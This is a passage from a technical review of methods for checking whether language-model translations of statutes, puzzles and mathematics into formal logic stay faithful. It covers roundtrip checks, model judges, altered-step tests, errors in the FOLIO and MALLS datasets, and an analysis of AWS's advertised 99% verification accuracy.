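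Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, start from a sentence that a person wrote, for which no reference exists. Their check has three steps, each in a separate call with no memory of the others:

1. The model translates the rule x into a formula y.
2. It translates y into an English text x′, without seeing x.
3. It translates x′ into a formula y′, without seeing x or y.

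Z3 then tests whether y and y′ are equivalent. The researchers applied this method to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with a fixed vocabulary for each area of law.

If the formulas differ, a model reads all four texts and decides which step was the first to change the meaning. It then repairs that step, using its explanation of the fault, and the system reruns any later steps. It allows three such repairs. The researchers compared this method with repairing a random step and with starting again from the original rule. These are the shares of rules that passed:

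| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

(GPT-5.2 produced no usable formula for one wildlife rule, so its last row covers 76 rules.)

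Diagnosis helped Claude but not GPT-5.2, which placed the fault in the first step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. This was largely because the prompt included an instruction to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 chose the first step in only 9% and 16% of cases. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures, the pass rates rose to 90.7% and 94.7%. Most of these results held in two complete reruns, but the small advantage of diagnosis over starting again disappeared for Claude on the wildlife rules.

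For some rules, no method worked. Sometimes the vocabulary lacked a predicate the rule needed, and the two formalizations used different substitutes. Other rules had nested conditions, or a speed or size limit that depended on something else. In rules with exceptions, the back-translation sometimes turned a clause that suspends a duty into a positive statement, so the last step formalized the opposite of the rule.

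### Do rules that pass keep their meaning?

The pass rates measure only how often y and y′ agree. To test whether agreement correlates with faithfulness, Amrollahi and colleagues compared each original rule x with its back-translation x′. They used BART, a small language model trained to detect whether one text follows from another, to estimate how likely each text was to follow from the other and how likely the two were to contradict each other. Based on these scores, they sorted the pairs into six categories: equivalent, strengthened, weakened, related, unrelated and contradictory. They counted the last two as drift in meaning.

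After repair of the diagnosed step, rules that still failed the check drifted more often than rules that passed:

| Rules and model | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 9.4% (12 of 128) | 13.6% (3 of 22) | 1.45 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 13.7% (17 of 124) | 34.6% (9 of 26) | 2.52 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 24.2% (16 of 66) | 45.5% (5 of 11) | 1.88 |
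| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 20.0% (12 of 60) | 37.5% (6 of 16) | 1.88 |

Across all repair methods, 16.2% of passing rules drifted. Some of the ratios depend on few rules. For traffic rules with Claude, three failing rules drifted, when two would have matched the rate among passing rules. The pooled numbers are more convincing, and the gap existed before any repair, when 15.1% of passing rules and 24.1% of failing ones drifted. Repair added 120 passes without changing the rate among passing rules, which suggests that the newly passing rules drifted no more often than the others.

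Drift is a noisy measure of mistranslation, though. It compares two English texts, so a bad back-translation counts as drift even if the formula is right. BART also has no special training in law and tends to rely on shared words. The back-translations often copied predicate names and were wordier than the statute, and BART tended to treat the extra words as a stricter rule. It classified only 42.4% of the passing pairs as equivalent, hardly more than the 38.4% of failing pairs.

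The researchers chose "unrelated" and "contradictory" as their measure because those categories separated passing rules from failing ones most clearly, which probably makes the ratios look better than they would on new data. The measure also excludes the "strengthened" category, where a dropped condition belongs, so a change from "every member who pays is insured" to "every member is insured" wouldn't count as drift.

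The paper's appendix reports that one of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formalizations with the original rules, without seeing whether they had passed. The researcher found a minor error, such as a wrong bound or scope, in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed, and no serious distortion in any. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance.

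The same evaluation shows that failures are often false alarms about the formula that matters. Eight of the 11 formalizations that failed were faithful, so the fault must have been in a later step. Claude's own diagnoses point the same way, since they placed more than half of the faults in the last step. (The researcher's diagnosis of the faulty step matched the system's in 7 of the 11 cases.)

### Errors that survive the round trip

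Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge a blind spot, which the insurance rule illustrates. Suppose the first translation drops the payment condition:

- x: Every member who pays is insured.
- y: ∀x (Member(x) → Insured(x))
- x′: Every member is insured.
- y′: ∀x (Member(x) → Insured(x))

The formulas y and y′ are identical, so the check passes. The back-translation can't restore the missing condition, because the model that writes it is given only y. A reversed implication would also pass the check, with the back-translation "everyone who is insured is a member who pays".

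The problem extends beyond omissions. Both formulas that Z3 compares come after the first translation, so the check directly tests only the two later steps. A model that performed those steps perfectly would pass every formula, however badly the formula misrepresented the rule. If formulas that pass are still more likely to be faithful, that may be because a rule that is hard to formalize once is hard to formalize again, or because a muddled formula is hard to describe. This connection could weaken as models improve at the later steps.

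Separate translations of x don't have this flaw, because each starts from the complete sentence. Comparing them misses a dropped condition only if every translation drops it. But two translations can share a mistake when they come from the same model or lack the same information. Amrollahi and colleagues formalize each rule alone, although another section of the statute may define the rule's terms or suspend the duty it imposes. A second translation of the same isolated rule also lacks that information, and may fill the gap with the same unstated legal assumption.

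How much a pass is worth depends on how many errors both formulas share. Let m be the share of translations that are wrong, q the share of wrong translations that pass, and r the share of correct ones that pass. Then:

- chance that a passing translation is wrong = mq / (mq + (1 − m)r).

As an illustration, take 1,000 translations, of which 200 are wrong, and suppose that 90% of the 800 correct ones pass:

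| Wrong translations that pass | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Overall pass rate | Chance of error after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 720 | 60 | 78% | 7.7% |
| 70% | 720 | 140 | 86% | 16.3% |
| 90% | 720 | 180 | 90% | 20.0% |

In the last row, wrong translations pass as often as correct ones, so passing the check doesn't change the chance of error. Yet this row has the highest pass rate. A method that raises the pass rate, as repair did for the Texas rules, may therefore be producing better formulas or just letting more errors through.

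The value of q for the Texas rules is unknown. If drift identified mistranslations perfectly, q would be 71% based on the counts after repair, because 57 of the 80 drifting rules passed. About 86% of the other rules passed, so the two rates would be close to those in the middle row. But drift is too noisy to determine q, and the human evaluation had only one error among its 14 passing rules, which is far too few to estimate it.

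### Comparing the back-translation with the source

A round-trip check can catch a dropped condition only if it compares the back-translation with the original sentence. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. It uses GPT-4o-mini to translate logic puzzles into propositional logic, which has connectives but no quantifiers, and then back into English. It scores the similarity of the two English texts from 0 to 100 by the words they share, giving more weight to rarer words, and rejects the translation if the score is below a threshold.

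At a threshold of 75, the system kept 67.7% of 2,100 translations. Of those it kept, 94.2% led to the right answer, compared with 94.46% of the full set. Rejecting about a third of the translations therefore did not improve accuracy, and about 95% of the rejected ones must also have led to the right answer.

That result makes the filter look useless, but the answer to each puzzle is only whether its constraints can all hold together, and a wrong formula can easily get that right. The comparison with reference formulas looks quite different:

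| Similarity score | Translations | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 800 | 98.3% |
| 80 to 90 | 471 | 95.6% |
| 70 to 80 | 277 | 85.2% |
| Below 70 | 552 | 54.1% |

Together, these rows imply that about 84% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference. Keeping only translations that scored 80 or more would leave 61% of them, and about 97% of those would be equivalent. The score is therefore much better at finding faithful translations than the accuracy figures suggest.

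The table also allows an estimate of how many translation errors an answer key misses. If 94.46% of the answers were right but only about 84% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, at least 10% of the translations gave the right answer from a wrong formula. That is nearly twice the share that gave a wrong answer. The estimate is rough because the paper doesn't explain how equivalence was tested. Many of the errors were probably missing constraints. The system was right on 99.81% of the puzzles that had a solution and 89.13% of those that had none, and leaving out a constraint can make an impossible puzzle solvable but can't make a solvable one impossible.

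Word overlap is still a crude test of meaning. "Every member who pays is insured" and "every member who pays is not insured" share almost all their words. Liu and colleagues state that their check doesn't test whether a formula means the same as its source. Statutes may also be harder to score than these puzzles, which were generated from formulas, because a faithful back-translation of a legal rule can use quite different words from the original.

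*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which translates statements about what a program should do, describes a more targeted comparison. It checks whether each clause in the source has a counterpart in the back-translation, and vice versa. If the payment condition were dropped, "who pays" in the source would have no counterpart. But a solver can't match the clauses because both texts are in English, so the check is only as reliable as the model or person matching them.

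## Can a model judge, a test or a human reader find the remaining errors?

Only a language model or a person can directly compare a formula with an English sentence. Researchers can instead test the translator on statements they know to be true or false, checking whether each formalization has the same truth value as the original statement.

### One verdict from a model judge

A model judge decides whether a formalization means the same thing as its source text. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tested three such judges on formulas from two widely used datasets. Each prompt contained a sentence, its formula, and a list of the symbols with their meanings. The judge answered "yes", "no" or "?", where "?" meant that the sentence was ambiguous or the model was unsure. If the answer was "no" or "?", the judge also wrote a replacement formula.

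Some versions of the prompt asked the model for step-by-step reasoning or included worked examples. The most sceptical version told it to assume the formula was wrong unless it searched for flaws and found none. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave verdicts that were less useful for directing human reviewers when the prompt was sceptical than when it was neutral.

A judge can reject a faithful formalization or accept an unfaithful one. To measure how often it makes each mistake, researchers need formalizations already known to be right or wrong. Two people with training in logic checked the 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set and found wrong formulas in 117. As a judge, Gemma rejected about 3% of the correct entries. It accepted roughly half of all the entries, and more than 97% of those were correct, so it missed at most about 4 of the 117 wrong ones.

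This is a very good result, but the task was easier than judging a new translation because the judge had a checked list of what each symbol meant, and 29 of the 117 wrong entries contained syntax errors, many of which a parser could have caught. The other two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, were less reliable. The paper's averages imply that, across all three models and both datasets, about one in ten accepted formulas was wrong. Similarly, at least 12% of the formalizations that Kim and colleagues' judge called faithful contained errors.

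### Linking regions of the text to regions of Lean

A verdict of "unfaithful" doesn't identify the error, and a verdict of "faithful" doesn't show that the judge considered every part of the sentence. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, therefore have the judge link regions of the source to regions of the formalization and label each link. Suppose the insurance rule has lost its payment condition and become ∀x (Member(x) → Insured(x)). The links would be:

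| Region of the source | Region of the formula | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | ∀x, Member(x) | faithful |
| who pays | none | unfaithful |
| is insured | Insured(x) | faithful |

A program then works out the overall verdict, which is "unfaithful" if any link is.

The judge also receives the definitions that the source and the Lean statement rely on. In one of the paper's examples, the source is a theorem about a vector space V from a linear algebra textbook, whose author explains earlier in the book that scalars may be real or complex. The Lean version in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, covers only the complex case. Nobody could detect this error from the theorem alone, but linking the earlier definition to the symbol ℂ in the Lean text reveals it.

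Four Lean experts annotated 460 statements in this way for FaithAlign, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues released in October 2026. Of its 4,982 links, 750 are unfaithful. Eight models then did the same task. The two middle columns below give the error rates for links that a model located, meaning its own link overlapped the experts' link at both ends. The last column gives an F1 score for finding defects, which also counts defects the model never located and gives partial credit for imprecise boundaries.

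| Model | Faithful links called unfaithful | Unfaithful links called faithful | Defect F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3% | 17.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.6% | 28.7% | 42.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.2% | 38.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.4% | 49.9% | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 60.2% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.2% | 47.2% | 18.7% |
| GLM-5 | 6.9% | 63.7% | 13.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 3.8% | 67.8% | 7.1% |

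All eight models were much more likely to excuse a defect than to invent one. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it approved 60% of the unfaithful links it had located. (The top five models ran at medium reasoning effort, so they might do better with more.)

Models never located most of the defects they missed. Astra produced no matching link for 69% of the defects involving context, although the relevant definitions were in its prompt. Asking again helped little, since a model on average missed 64% of the defects in all three attempts.

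Astra's overall verdicts were nevertheless good, with an accuracy of 93.1% averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements. It succeeded on about 71% of those with one defect (inferred from the figures) and only 4.5% of those with more. A judge can give the right verdict without finding every defect, because a single unfaithful link makes the whole statement unfaithful. The scoring is also strict about boundaries, but a more lenient version raised the 34.3% only to 39.2%.

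Linking regions therefore helps mainly with repair. A report that "who pays" has no counterpart shows what the translator should add, which the verdict "unfaithful" alone does not. The repaired version needs another check, because the judge has probably missed any other defects. It is unclear whether linking also makes the overall verdict more accurate, because Feng and colleagues derive every verdict from the links and have no direct verdicts from the same models for comparison.

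They also tested whether models notice missing information, using 85 statements whose correct verdict depends on a definition or convention left out of the prompt. One is Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The Lean version covers every triangle with two equal sides, which is faithful if "isosceles" means at least two equal sides but too broad if it means exactly two, as it did for Euclid. When the prompt gave no definition, Astra called the Lean version faithful in all three attempts.

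Astra identified only 28.2% of the 85 statements as undecidable, and no other model did better. When given each of the two possible readings in turn, it judged both correctly for 96.9% of the statements. Astra can apply a stated convention, but it usually doesn't flag when its judgment depends on an unstated one.

### Turning true steps into false ones

A model judge can misread a formalization just as a translator can misread a sentence. The test in *FaithformBench* relies on Lean instead. A faithful Lean version of a reasoning step must be true if the step is valid and false if it is invalid. The researchers take valid steps, have a model make each one invalid, and give both versions to the translator.

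Take the earlier example of a student who concludes c > a instead of a > c. With ⊢ for "therefore", the faithful translations of the valid step and the altered one are:

- a > b, b > c ⊢ a > c
- a > b, b > c ⊢ c > a

A prover tries to prove each statement and its negation. It can prove the statement that ends in a > c. It can prove the negation of the one that ends in c > a by finding numbers that satisfy both premises but not the conclusion, such as 3, 2 and 1.

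If the translator corrects the c > a in an invalid step to a > c, the prover succeeds and Lean confirms that the resulting statement is true. The researchers call this silent correction. The opposite failure, error induction, turns a valid step into a false statement. If the prover can prove neither the statement nor its negation, the test records no error of meaning.

The researchers describe the test as sound, meaning that a failure reliably indicates an unfaithful translation. This depends on nearly all the original steps being valid and nearly all the altered ones being invalid. The 12,784 original steps come from 1,179 solutions to mathematics problems that human experts had marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 altered the steps, and three model judges rated an average of 97.8% of the alterations as successful. Four people checked a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgment on 95.9%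 of it. Removing the unsuccessful alterations changed no score by more than 0.01.

A valid step can also depend on a condition that its text leaves out. One step in the benchmark states an identity that holds for the roots of a certain cubic equation. Herald, one of the translators, stated it for any three complex numbers whose product is 1, and the prover refuted it with 1, −1 and −1. The researchers attribute such failures to literal translation that ignores implicit assumptions. The test counts these translations as unfaithful, but some would be correct under a strict policy of adding nothing to the text.

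Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A translator could get a perfect score by writing 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one, which would preserve only whether each step is valid. The researchers therefore call their overall score a lower bound on unfaithfulness.

Silent correction can take less obvious forms than writing the right answer. These are examples from the paper:

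| Translator | Altered step | What the translator wrote | Why Lean accepts a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | It is the correct sum. |
| GPT-5.2 | A line segment is 12 units long (correct length 13). | 12 = 12 | The geometry is gone. |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | the same equation, with n a natural number | Lean rounds such fractions down, so both sides are 0. |
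| Kimina | If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (correct value 45). | the same claim, with x a natural number | No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | the same equation, as both premise and conclusion | The premise is the conclusion. |

The Qwen and Kimina statements look almost exactly like their sources. A judge who compared only the visible symbols could easily approve them.

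### Results by system

The researchers tested four small translators trained to write Lean (Goedel, StepFun, Kimina and Herald) and four much larger general-purpose models. Among the small translators, Goedel handled valid steps best. It had the lowest overall rate of error induction and was the only one to produce unusable output for fewer than 10% of the steps from the three harder problem sets. But it also silently corrected the most invalid steps on those sets. On grade-school problems, all four small translators often silently corrected invalid steps.

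The overall score, where lower is better, adds the share of steps with unusable output to the average of the two error rates. By this measure, Goedel came first among the small translators, followed by StepFun and then, further behind, Kimina and Herald. The score can mislead anyone who wants to check reasoning. A translator that always produced usable Lean and never harmed a valid step, but silently corrected 40% of the invalid ones, would score 20%. One that made no errors of meaning but produced unusable output for 25% of its inputs would score worse, at 25%. The second translator would be safer, because a system can detect output that doesn't compile.

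All the general-purpose models silently corrected fewer steps than the small translators did. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had better overall scores than Goedel on every problem set. The paper suggests that silent correction is a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the general-purpose models are also larger and their prompt included an instruction not to correct the user's mathematics. The prompt also had a worked example in which an incorrect sum was translated without being corrected.

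The researchers repeated the test on the small translators with alterations made by fixed rules, such as changing the last number in a step. The rate at which Goedel's altered steps were proved rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. The researchers argue that these simpler errors are easier for a strong model to detect and correct. Another possible reason is that the rules sometimes leave a step true, as when they change "17 is odd" to "13 is odd". But Kimina's rate rose by less than 2 points with the same alterations, so this probably explains only part of Goedel's increase.

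Silent correction defeats the purpose of checking reasoning, though it does little harm when somebody has mistyped a theorem they want proved. The checker would report the student's c > a as valid, because the prover receives a > c. If the translator corrected every mistake this way, every step would pass, and a pass would give no information about the student's work. LeanSide's repair loop also tended to silently correct students' real mistakes.

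Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) warn in *VeryTrace* that a translator that sees both the question and the reasoning may leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates, which makes the reasoning look valid. In their system, one model first extracts the facts and constraints from the question without seeing the reasoning, and another model then translates the reasoning. The reasoning therefore can't influence which constraints are extracted, but the second model can still make translation errors, such as changing c > a to a > c.

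### What two reviewers found in FOLIO and MALLS

People wrote FOLIO's formulas, and MALLS's creators described its 1,000 test sentences as human-checked. Two members of Brunello's team reviewed FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 MALLS test sentences. As a control, they reviewed 213 student exercises that instructors had already validated with an automatic tool.

| | FOLIO | MALLS | Student exercises |
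|---|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 | 213 |
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) | 0 |
| Wrong because of syntax | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| Ambiguous sentence | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) | 18 (8%) |

One of the MALLS errors is a reversed implication, the students' most frequent mistake. The sentence is "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." The original formula meant that every relaxing vacation has both, whereas the corrected one means that a vacation with both is relaxing:

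- Original: ∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x))
- Corrected: ∀x (Vacation(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x) → Relaxing(x)))

FOLIO's 42.5% error rate overstates how often individual sentences are wrong, because 73 of its entries are whole stories of about six sentences, and one mistake makes the entire entry wrong. If each wrong entry contains only one wrong sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong, which is still well above an earlier estimate that 11% of the set contained errors.

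The reviewers also corrected 17 of the 202 answer labels in FOLIO. Kim and colleagues used almost the same problems, so incorrect labels may explain some of their cases in which a formalization was judged faithful but proved an answer that didn't match the label.

Models score higher when the reference formulas are corrected. Gemma's translation accuracy on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and the other two models gained 11 and 13 points. However, the models also received a cleaned-up list of symbols for the corrected version, so the corrected formulas may not account for all of the gain.

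A single expert reading is a useful check but not a reliable final one. The two reviewers each reviewed half of the entries and then checked the other's half. Before discussion, they disagreed on 9.1% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS entries about whether the original formula was correct, and slightly more often about whether a sentence was ambiguous. Experts had also curated ProofNet, and another group of experts had to correct its statement about complex vector spaces.

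### Using a judge to direct reviewers

Expert review is also slow. Feng and colleagues' four annotators needed about eight person-months for roughly 600 items, though they were marking every link as well as looking for errors. A model judge can save some of this time by ranking the most suspicious entries first.

Brunello and colleagues simulated this with their three-way verdicts. The reviewer reads any malformed outputs first, then the entries marked "?", then "no", and finally "yes". Without a judge, the reviewer reads the original entries in random order. Since 57.5% of FOLIO's entries start out correct, the expected accuracy after reviewing a share h of them is:

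- accuracy = 0.575 + 0.425h

Without Gemma's help, a reviewer has to read about 76% of the entries in both FOLIO and MALLS to reach 90% accuracy. With Gemma's help, the reviewer has to read only about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS.

Much of the reduction in human review comes from the model's corrections rather than from the order of review. When Gemma rejects a formula, the model's replacement goes into the dataset before anyone has read it. With the best prompt, the MALLS sample reached 90% after the reviewer had read only one entry, so the replacements must already have brought it close to that level.

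The simulated reviewer also corrected every error it came across. Real reviewers would miss some, so they would need to read more entries to reach the same accuracy, and one entry in ten would still be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable in training data, but it would be high for a set of legal rules.

All the reviewers in these studies had training in logic or Lean, so their results don't show how well other people would find errors. Expertise in the subject may not be enough, since most of the lawyers in the *Catala* study missed the planted bug. Someone who can't read formulas could read an English paraphrase, but it helps only if it describes the formula accurately. A list linking phrases in the text to parts of the formula might be easier to use. A reader without training could recognize that "who pays" matters and ask why it has no counterpart in the formula, but only if the model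 that made the list detected the gap.

### Which check can find which error

In the table below, "sometimes" means that a check can reveal the error but may miss it, and "no" means that the check makes no comparison that would reveal it. "Altered steps" is the FaithformBench test. It works only on steps already known to be valid or invalid, so for a new question it can indicate how far to trust the translator but can't check the translation itself.

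| Error | Solver or compiler | Comparing two translations | Round trip | Model judge | Altered steps | Expert reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula doesn't run | yes | yes | yes | sometimes | yes | sometimes |
| The axioms contradict each other | yes, given enough time | sometimes | no | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |
| A condition is missing, an implication is reversed or an axiom is invented | sometimes, if the number of right answers is known | sometimes | no | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |
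| The translator silently corrected a false claim | no | sometimes | no | sometimes | yes, if the prover finds a proof | sometimes |
| The statement relies on a wrong definition | no | no | no | sometimes, if it has the definition | sometimes | sometimes |
| The meaning depends on missing context | no | sometimes | no | sometimes | no | sometimes |
| The source misstates what its writer meant | no | no | no | no | no | sometimes, with knowledge of the subject |

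## What remains of the claim that this reasoning is faithful by construction?

Any of these checks can overlook a missing condition or an invented axiom, so adding a check to a system doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. Whether the system can still be called "faithful by construction" depends on which of two claims is meant.

A correct solver is enough to establish the weak claim, that the answer follows from the formalization the system displays. The strong claim, that the system's reasoning is faithful all the way from the question to the answer, also needs a faithful translation and, if "reasoning" includes the model's own work, an account of how the model arrived at that translation.

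### Who makes which claim

Logic-LM makes the weak claim, that the reasoning is faithful only if the problem formulation is correct. Lyu and colleagues come closer to the strong claim. They advertise a "faithfulness guarantee" on their project page, but they also list the interpretability of the translation stage as an open challenge.

In *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts facts, rules and constraints from a text into a graph, removes those it considers irrelevant, and writes code for Z3, Prover9 or Pyke. The paper describes the output as "a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment" and the reasoning process as "both transparent and logically sound", but concedes in the next paragraph that the solver guarantees validity and not soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also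 true. The concession is the accurate description, because the system answered only 57.85% of the AR-LSAT questions correctly, and proofs from faithful premises could hardly go wrong that often.

Amazon makes a stronger claim to general audiences than to technical readers. Its cloud division, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised customers "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook, an Amazon scientist who works on the service, said that it lets customers "prove correctness for their own AI outputs". AWS's technical documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, makes the weaker claim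 that the validation result is correct if the translation is, and warns that the translation step "may contain errors" because language models perform it.

### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon also advertises an accuracy of up to 99% for the service. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the figure in its title but doesn't define it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still advertised "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026.

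The likely source is a measure that An, Bayless and colleagues, who built the service, call soundness in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Logicians use the word differently. First, a language model translates a policy document into logical rules. Later, when a chatbot answers a customer's question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. The service approves the answer if the rules and premises entail the conclusion and all three translations agree.

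They tested it on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents, three times each. Nobody had corrected the rules by hand. The results were:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

These counts give four different rates:

- soundness, 1 minus wrong approvals as a share of all decisions: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- precision, the share of approvals that were right: 169/179 = 94.4%
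- recall, the share of valid answers that the service approved: 169/1,131 = 14.9%
- accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right: 717/1,689 = 42.4%

If the advertised 99% is the soundness figure, "accuracy" is the wrong word for it, and "detecting correct responses" sounds like recall, which was 14.9%. A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved 179 of the 1,689 answers at random would have a soundness of 96.5%, despite making about 59 wrong approvals.

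An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, and they report recall alongside it. They chose soundness because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval, and the company can send unapproved answers to a person or back to the chatbot for revision. That is a sensible measure for the company, but a customer who has just received an approved answer needs to know the precision, which is the share of approvals that are correct. About one approval in 18 was wrong.

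The test also provides little evidence that the solver made approvals more reliable. When three model judges had to agree, without a solver, 30 of their 396 approvals (7.6%) were wrong, compared with 5.6% for the service. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the judges recognized more than twice as many valid answers as the service did. In the first version of the paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) called 99% soundness "unattainable" by existing approaches. The revised version drops that word and includes a score of 99.9% for the first-order-logic system LINC, which reached it by approving only 76 answers.

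### Does it help to move the problem into the translation?

The case against translate-then-execute systems is that they move the opaque step instead of removing it. The language model chooses the premises for the solver's deductions, and users may trust those premises more because a solver was involved. In an example from AWS's documentation, the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass as valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake. The service would probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, but someone who looked only at the verdict would miss it.

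The argument for these systems is that a translation into formal code is easier to check than an ordinary chain-of-thought. The reader has to check only how the model understood the question, rather than also checking every deduction in a chain that may not have produced the answer.

An example from An and colleagues supports both sides. A park charges $50 for admission, reduced by 25% in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of the admission fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar and come in blocks of five, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax "applies to the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough to get in during the low season, and the chatbot says no.

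- Without credits, the fee is 37.50 × 0.6 + 10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax.
- With credits, the fee is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The senior covers $15 of it with credits that cost $9, so the expense is $32.125, or $35.34 with tax.

The senior can therefore get in. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, both accepted the chatbot's "no", while the solver found the combination that refutes it. But the solver's result depends on what the tax applies to. If the park taxes the $38.125 fee instead of the visitor's expense, the total is $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver calculates correctly under either reading. The formalization helps because it puts the choice in one rule, where someone who knows the park's policy can correct it.

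People can also test a set of rules before using it. The service generates scenarios that the rules allow, and an expert says whether each should be possible. Because the solver derives these scenarios directly from the rules, any scenario the expert rejects is evidence of a faulty rule, not a mistake in translating a customer's question. For readers who don't know logic, the service uses fixed templates to put each rule into English, so no language model can distort the paraphrase.

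An and colleagues tried this kind of review on Ryanair's refund policy. One rule denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but the policy makes an exception elsewhere for those denied boarding. The translator had written both rules without connecting them, and the solver reported a contradiction. Before review, 2 of the service's 13 approvals were wrong. After several person-hours of review, all 20 approvals were right, and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the reviewers had already used some of the 62 test cases, and 20 correct approvals in a row could occur even if the true error rate were 10%.

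One such review can serve thousands of questions, but any error the reviewers miss affects every customer the wrong rule applies to. The review also covers only the policy, and the service still has to translate each new question and answer. Suppose the rule is that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave. If a model translates "I've been working here for 2 years" as `tenureMonths = 2`, the solver can't confirm that a full-time employee qualifies, even though the rule is correct. AWS advises customers to prevent this by writing in the variable's description that two years means 24 months, but that description is in English and the solver never uses it.

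The size of the formalization limits what review can achieve. An and colleagues' translator produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. At two minutes per rule, reading the rules once would take about 49 hours, and if reviewers missed faults in 1% of them, about 15 faulty rules would remain. An and colleagues say that inspection becomes difficult when many complex rules interact.

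The defenders are therefore right about a few dozen rules that a subject expert has read and tested and a company applies to many similar questions. They are also right about a one-line program for the problem about Rob and Royce, which anyone who reads arithmetic can check in seconds. The critics are right when a system writes a long formalization for a single question and nobody reads it, or when the only person who sees it is a customer who can't understand it. Whether the approach works also depends on the subject. In an article for Fortune (2025), an AWS scientist recommended it for questions such as eligibility for family medical leave, where people can write down what counts as true, but doubted that anyone could do the same for what makes a poem good.

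### Why translation between formal languages is different

Programmers already rely on a kind of translation that mathematicians have proved correct. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, a podcast episode, the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher describes CompCert, a program that translates C into the assembly code that a processor runs. Its developers used a proof assistant to show that the assembly code has the same meaning as the C code. If T is the translator, the theorem has roughly this form:

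- for every C program p that T accepts, the meaning of p in C = the meaning of T(p) in assembly.

A proof can compare the two sides of the equation because both have mathematical definitions. When x is a question in English and T(x) is its formalization, only T(x) has a mathematically defined meaning. No agreed function maps an arbitrary English sentence to its exact meaning, so nobody can state the theorem that x and T(x) mean the same thing, let alone prove it.

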